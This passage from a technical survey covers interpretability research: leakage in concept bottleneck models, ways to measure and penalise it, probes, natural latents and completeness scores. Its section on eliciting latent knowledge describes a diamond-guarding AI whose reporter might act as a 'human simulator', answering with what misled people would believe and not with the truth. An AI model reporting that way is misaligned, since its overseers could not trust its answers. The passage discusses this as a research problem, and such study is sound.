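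An obvious remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) tried this on the bird photographs in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A joint model that passed on probabilities identified 82.1% of the birds but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of the pictures. A yes-or-no model identified 79.5% and got all the concepts right in 68.0%. When each prediction also took account of the earlier ones, so that the model could learn which concepts exclude each other, these figures rose to 81.7% and 81.4%. Some leakage is still possible, though, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information about a picture.

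### Measuring and removing leakage

The simplest measure of leakage, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses, is how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. It misses leakage that doesn't improve the model's answers. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures how much information the predicted concepts add about the answer once the true concepts are known.

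A low score for extra information may only mean that the model ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores four designs on how much extra information their concepts carry about the answer and about other concepts. An energy-based model scored 0.0017 and 0.0000, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for a standard concept bottleneck. Its scores were low because it predicts the answer from the image, bypassing the concepts.

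Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for information about properties that they had deliberately left unnamed. They also trained models with a penalty against leakage. In these models, a small extra component predicts each concept neuron's value from the true concept alone, and training penalises the difference between the predicted and actual values. This discourages variation that the concept doesn't explain. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with models trained under the strongest penalty. Leakage here is the share of the uncertainty about the unnamed properties that the concept neurons remove, beyond what the true concepts already reveal.

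| Pictures | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Simple 3D scenes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Other animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the named concepts carry little information about the answer, so most of the ordinary models' accuracy depended on leaked information. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lower accuracy as a defect, since the models predict the concepts about as well as before and have lost only information they were not supposed to use. That defence is weaker for the small photographs, where the penalty lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026)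 also reports that similar penalties reduced leakage, on three datasets and with several designs.

### Can leakage be harmless?

When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't be fully accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues for giving the missing information a separate place in the model. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed neurons identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost as well.

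Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed part holds everything about the answer that the concepts lack, and if what each concept contributes stays in its own neuron. To encourage this, training also penalised wrong answers given when every concept was set to its true value. The trained model used the named concepts much as the model without leakage did. Of the five most important inputs for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the model without leakage. A model trained without the extra penalty shared only 2.0 with the model without leakage.

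A few months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when one of these conditions holds exactly and the other almost exactly. The second part of the network learns from combinations of predicted concepts and unnamed signals, including the first part's typical mistakes. Correcting a mistake without changing the unnamed signals can create a combination that never occurred in training. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the two conditions are not enough, because a correction's effect also depends on how the second part uses its input.

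In practice people correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Even with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, in 91.2% of the orders the average error was at some stage higher than with no corrections. The increase was small, averaging 0.0054 at the worst stage. Penalising every correction that increased the error reduced that share to 51.4% and barely changed accuracy (78.2% to 78.1%).

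### Translating the network or predicting the labeller

A concept bottleneck model is trained with the true value of every concept, but the labels for a probe generally come from people, who can be wrong. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. If a thief tampers with the camera, the forecast may show a safe diamond, but the predictor must have represented the tampering to forecast the picture correctly. Researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal variables and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but they can train it only on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

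Two different reporters fit those labels. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator uses that to calculate whether the diamond is in the vault or in a thief's bag. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers unless the video misleads the person.

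The same ambiguity can arise in the maze. Suppose the cheese was in the top right corner throughout training, and the people labelling the mazes can't see it but know it has always been there, so they always label its position "top right corner". A direct translator reads the program's record of where the cheese is, and a human simulator reads where the corner is. The real maze-solving networks encoded both positions. Both probes match every label, and a researcher could call either one a cheese probe. When the cheese moves, the direct translator outputs its new position, but the human simulator still outputs the corner, as the labellers would.

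More labels of the same kind can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, and mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If the labellers got the cheese's location wrong in one of 100 training mazes, the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator matches only 99% of them. A linear probe is too simple to reproduce a person's reasoning, but the network may already contain an estimate of what people would believe, in which case the probe only has to read that estimate.

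Researchers have proposed ways to favour the direct translator. A human simulator's answers depend only on what a person can see, so one suggestion in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could also get this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Another entry, *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human*, proposed forcing the predictor to rely on the reporter's answers, so that a human simulator would lose information the predictor needs. This is a concept bottleneck with answers in place of concepts. The leakage experiments suggest that it could fail because training might encode the missing information in the details of the answers.

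### Natural latents

All of this assumes that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent can be sure that it does. Their two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, both make predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with hidden variables, or latents, and the two may use different ones. Alice's latent A is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent B under three conditions:

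1. **Agreement:** Alice and Bob give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
2. **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other given A, and also given B. Each latent therefore accounts for everything the observations have in common.
3. **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to determine A.

In outline, the proof is that B accounts for everything the two observations have in common, and A is one of those things because anyone can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. B must therefore determine A. Redundancy is also necessary if the guarantee is to cover every latent Bob might choose. He could choose X₁ itself, or X₂, so A has to be a function of each one separately.

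In the maze, the two observations could be the left and right halves of the picture. Suppose the halves are random and unrelated, except that all the walls have the same colour and there is only one piece of cheese. Either half then shows the wall colour and which half contains the cheese, and these two facts are all that the halves have in common. A researcher's concepts of "wall colour" and "cheese on the left" would therefore be guaranteed to translate. The guarantee would not cover the cheese's exact square, because if the cheese is on the left, the right half shows only that it is somewhere else. It would cover the square if the observations were two successive pictures of the same maze, because both would show it.

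Real concepts seldom meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also bound the error:

uncertainty about A given B ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

All three quantities are in bits. The mediation error measures how far the observations are from being independent given B, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about A that remains after seeing only one observation. For example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Let A be the side that came up more often in the first round, and let B be the coin's bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Seeing only the second round leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, mainly because the coin might be almost fair. The bias therefore determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing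 about the coin.

Wentworth and Lorell report no test on trained networks, so their result doesn't show that such networks meet the theorem's conditions. Even the first condition is hard to apply to the maze program, which outputs moves and makes no predictions about pictures. A language model does predict text, but not exactly as a person would, and the theorem assumes exact agreement.

A network that met all the conditions could still be hard to read. The theorem guarantees that some function from B to A exists, but without a stable format like the one Ruthenis hoped for, that function could be too complicated for any reasonable probe. The theorem also doesn't help distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because both would still fit the same labels. It may help in choosing what to probe for, since a quantity that shows up in several separate parts of the input is a better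 candidate than one that shows up in only one.

### What to do when the fit is poor

A researcher whose labels fit badly can at least report how much they leave out. Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score for this:

completeness = information the concepts give about the answer ÷ information the concepts and the input together give about it

If the concepts give 1.2 bits and the concepts and input together give 1.5, completeness is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. A researcher could do something similar at an interface in an ordinary network. In the maze program, they could reconstruct the two numbers from the label "direction of the path" alone, feed the reconstruction to the chooser, and count how many moves change. If many do, the information missing from the label matters even if nobody can name it, as with the residual subspace that networks needed for judging both motion and colour.

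A single signal may also need several labels. Mahinpei and colleagues tested every concept on every neuron and found that each neuron predicted the other concepts better than chance, not just its own. This test can only find concepts that someone has thought of. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a probe that depends less on existing labels. It receives only a yes-or-no label but divides the examples into its own subclasses, which researchers then compare with known categories. In language models, it found some familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person, and some that the standard labels lacked, such as a division between large and small numbers.

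If two labels fit equally well, researchers need inputs on which the labels differ. Moving the cheese is enough to separate "cheese" from "corner". To separate a direct translator from a human simulator, researchers need cases where they know the truth and the labellers would get it wrong. They can create such cases by hiding information from the labellers, but not for facts that nobody can check.

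Researchers can also describe a signal by its effect on its reader, without naming the signal. Koh and colleagues used interventions to obtain such explanations, for example that a model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not judged the joint space too narrow. An unnamed number in the maze program might be described as "raising this by 0.1 makes the mouse turn left at a fork". That description would hold only for the readers and the range of inputs that the researcher tested. Interventions can reveal leakage too. If the neuron for "has wings" carried only what its name implies, changing its output from 0.71 to 0.73 would hardly affect the species the model predicts. If the prediction changes from a tern to a gull, the name is wrong or incomplete.
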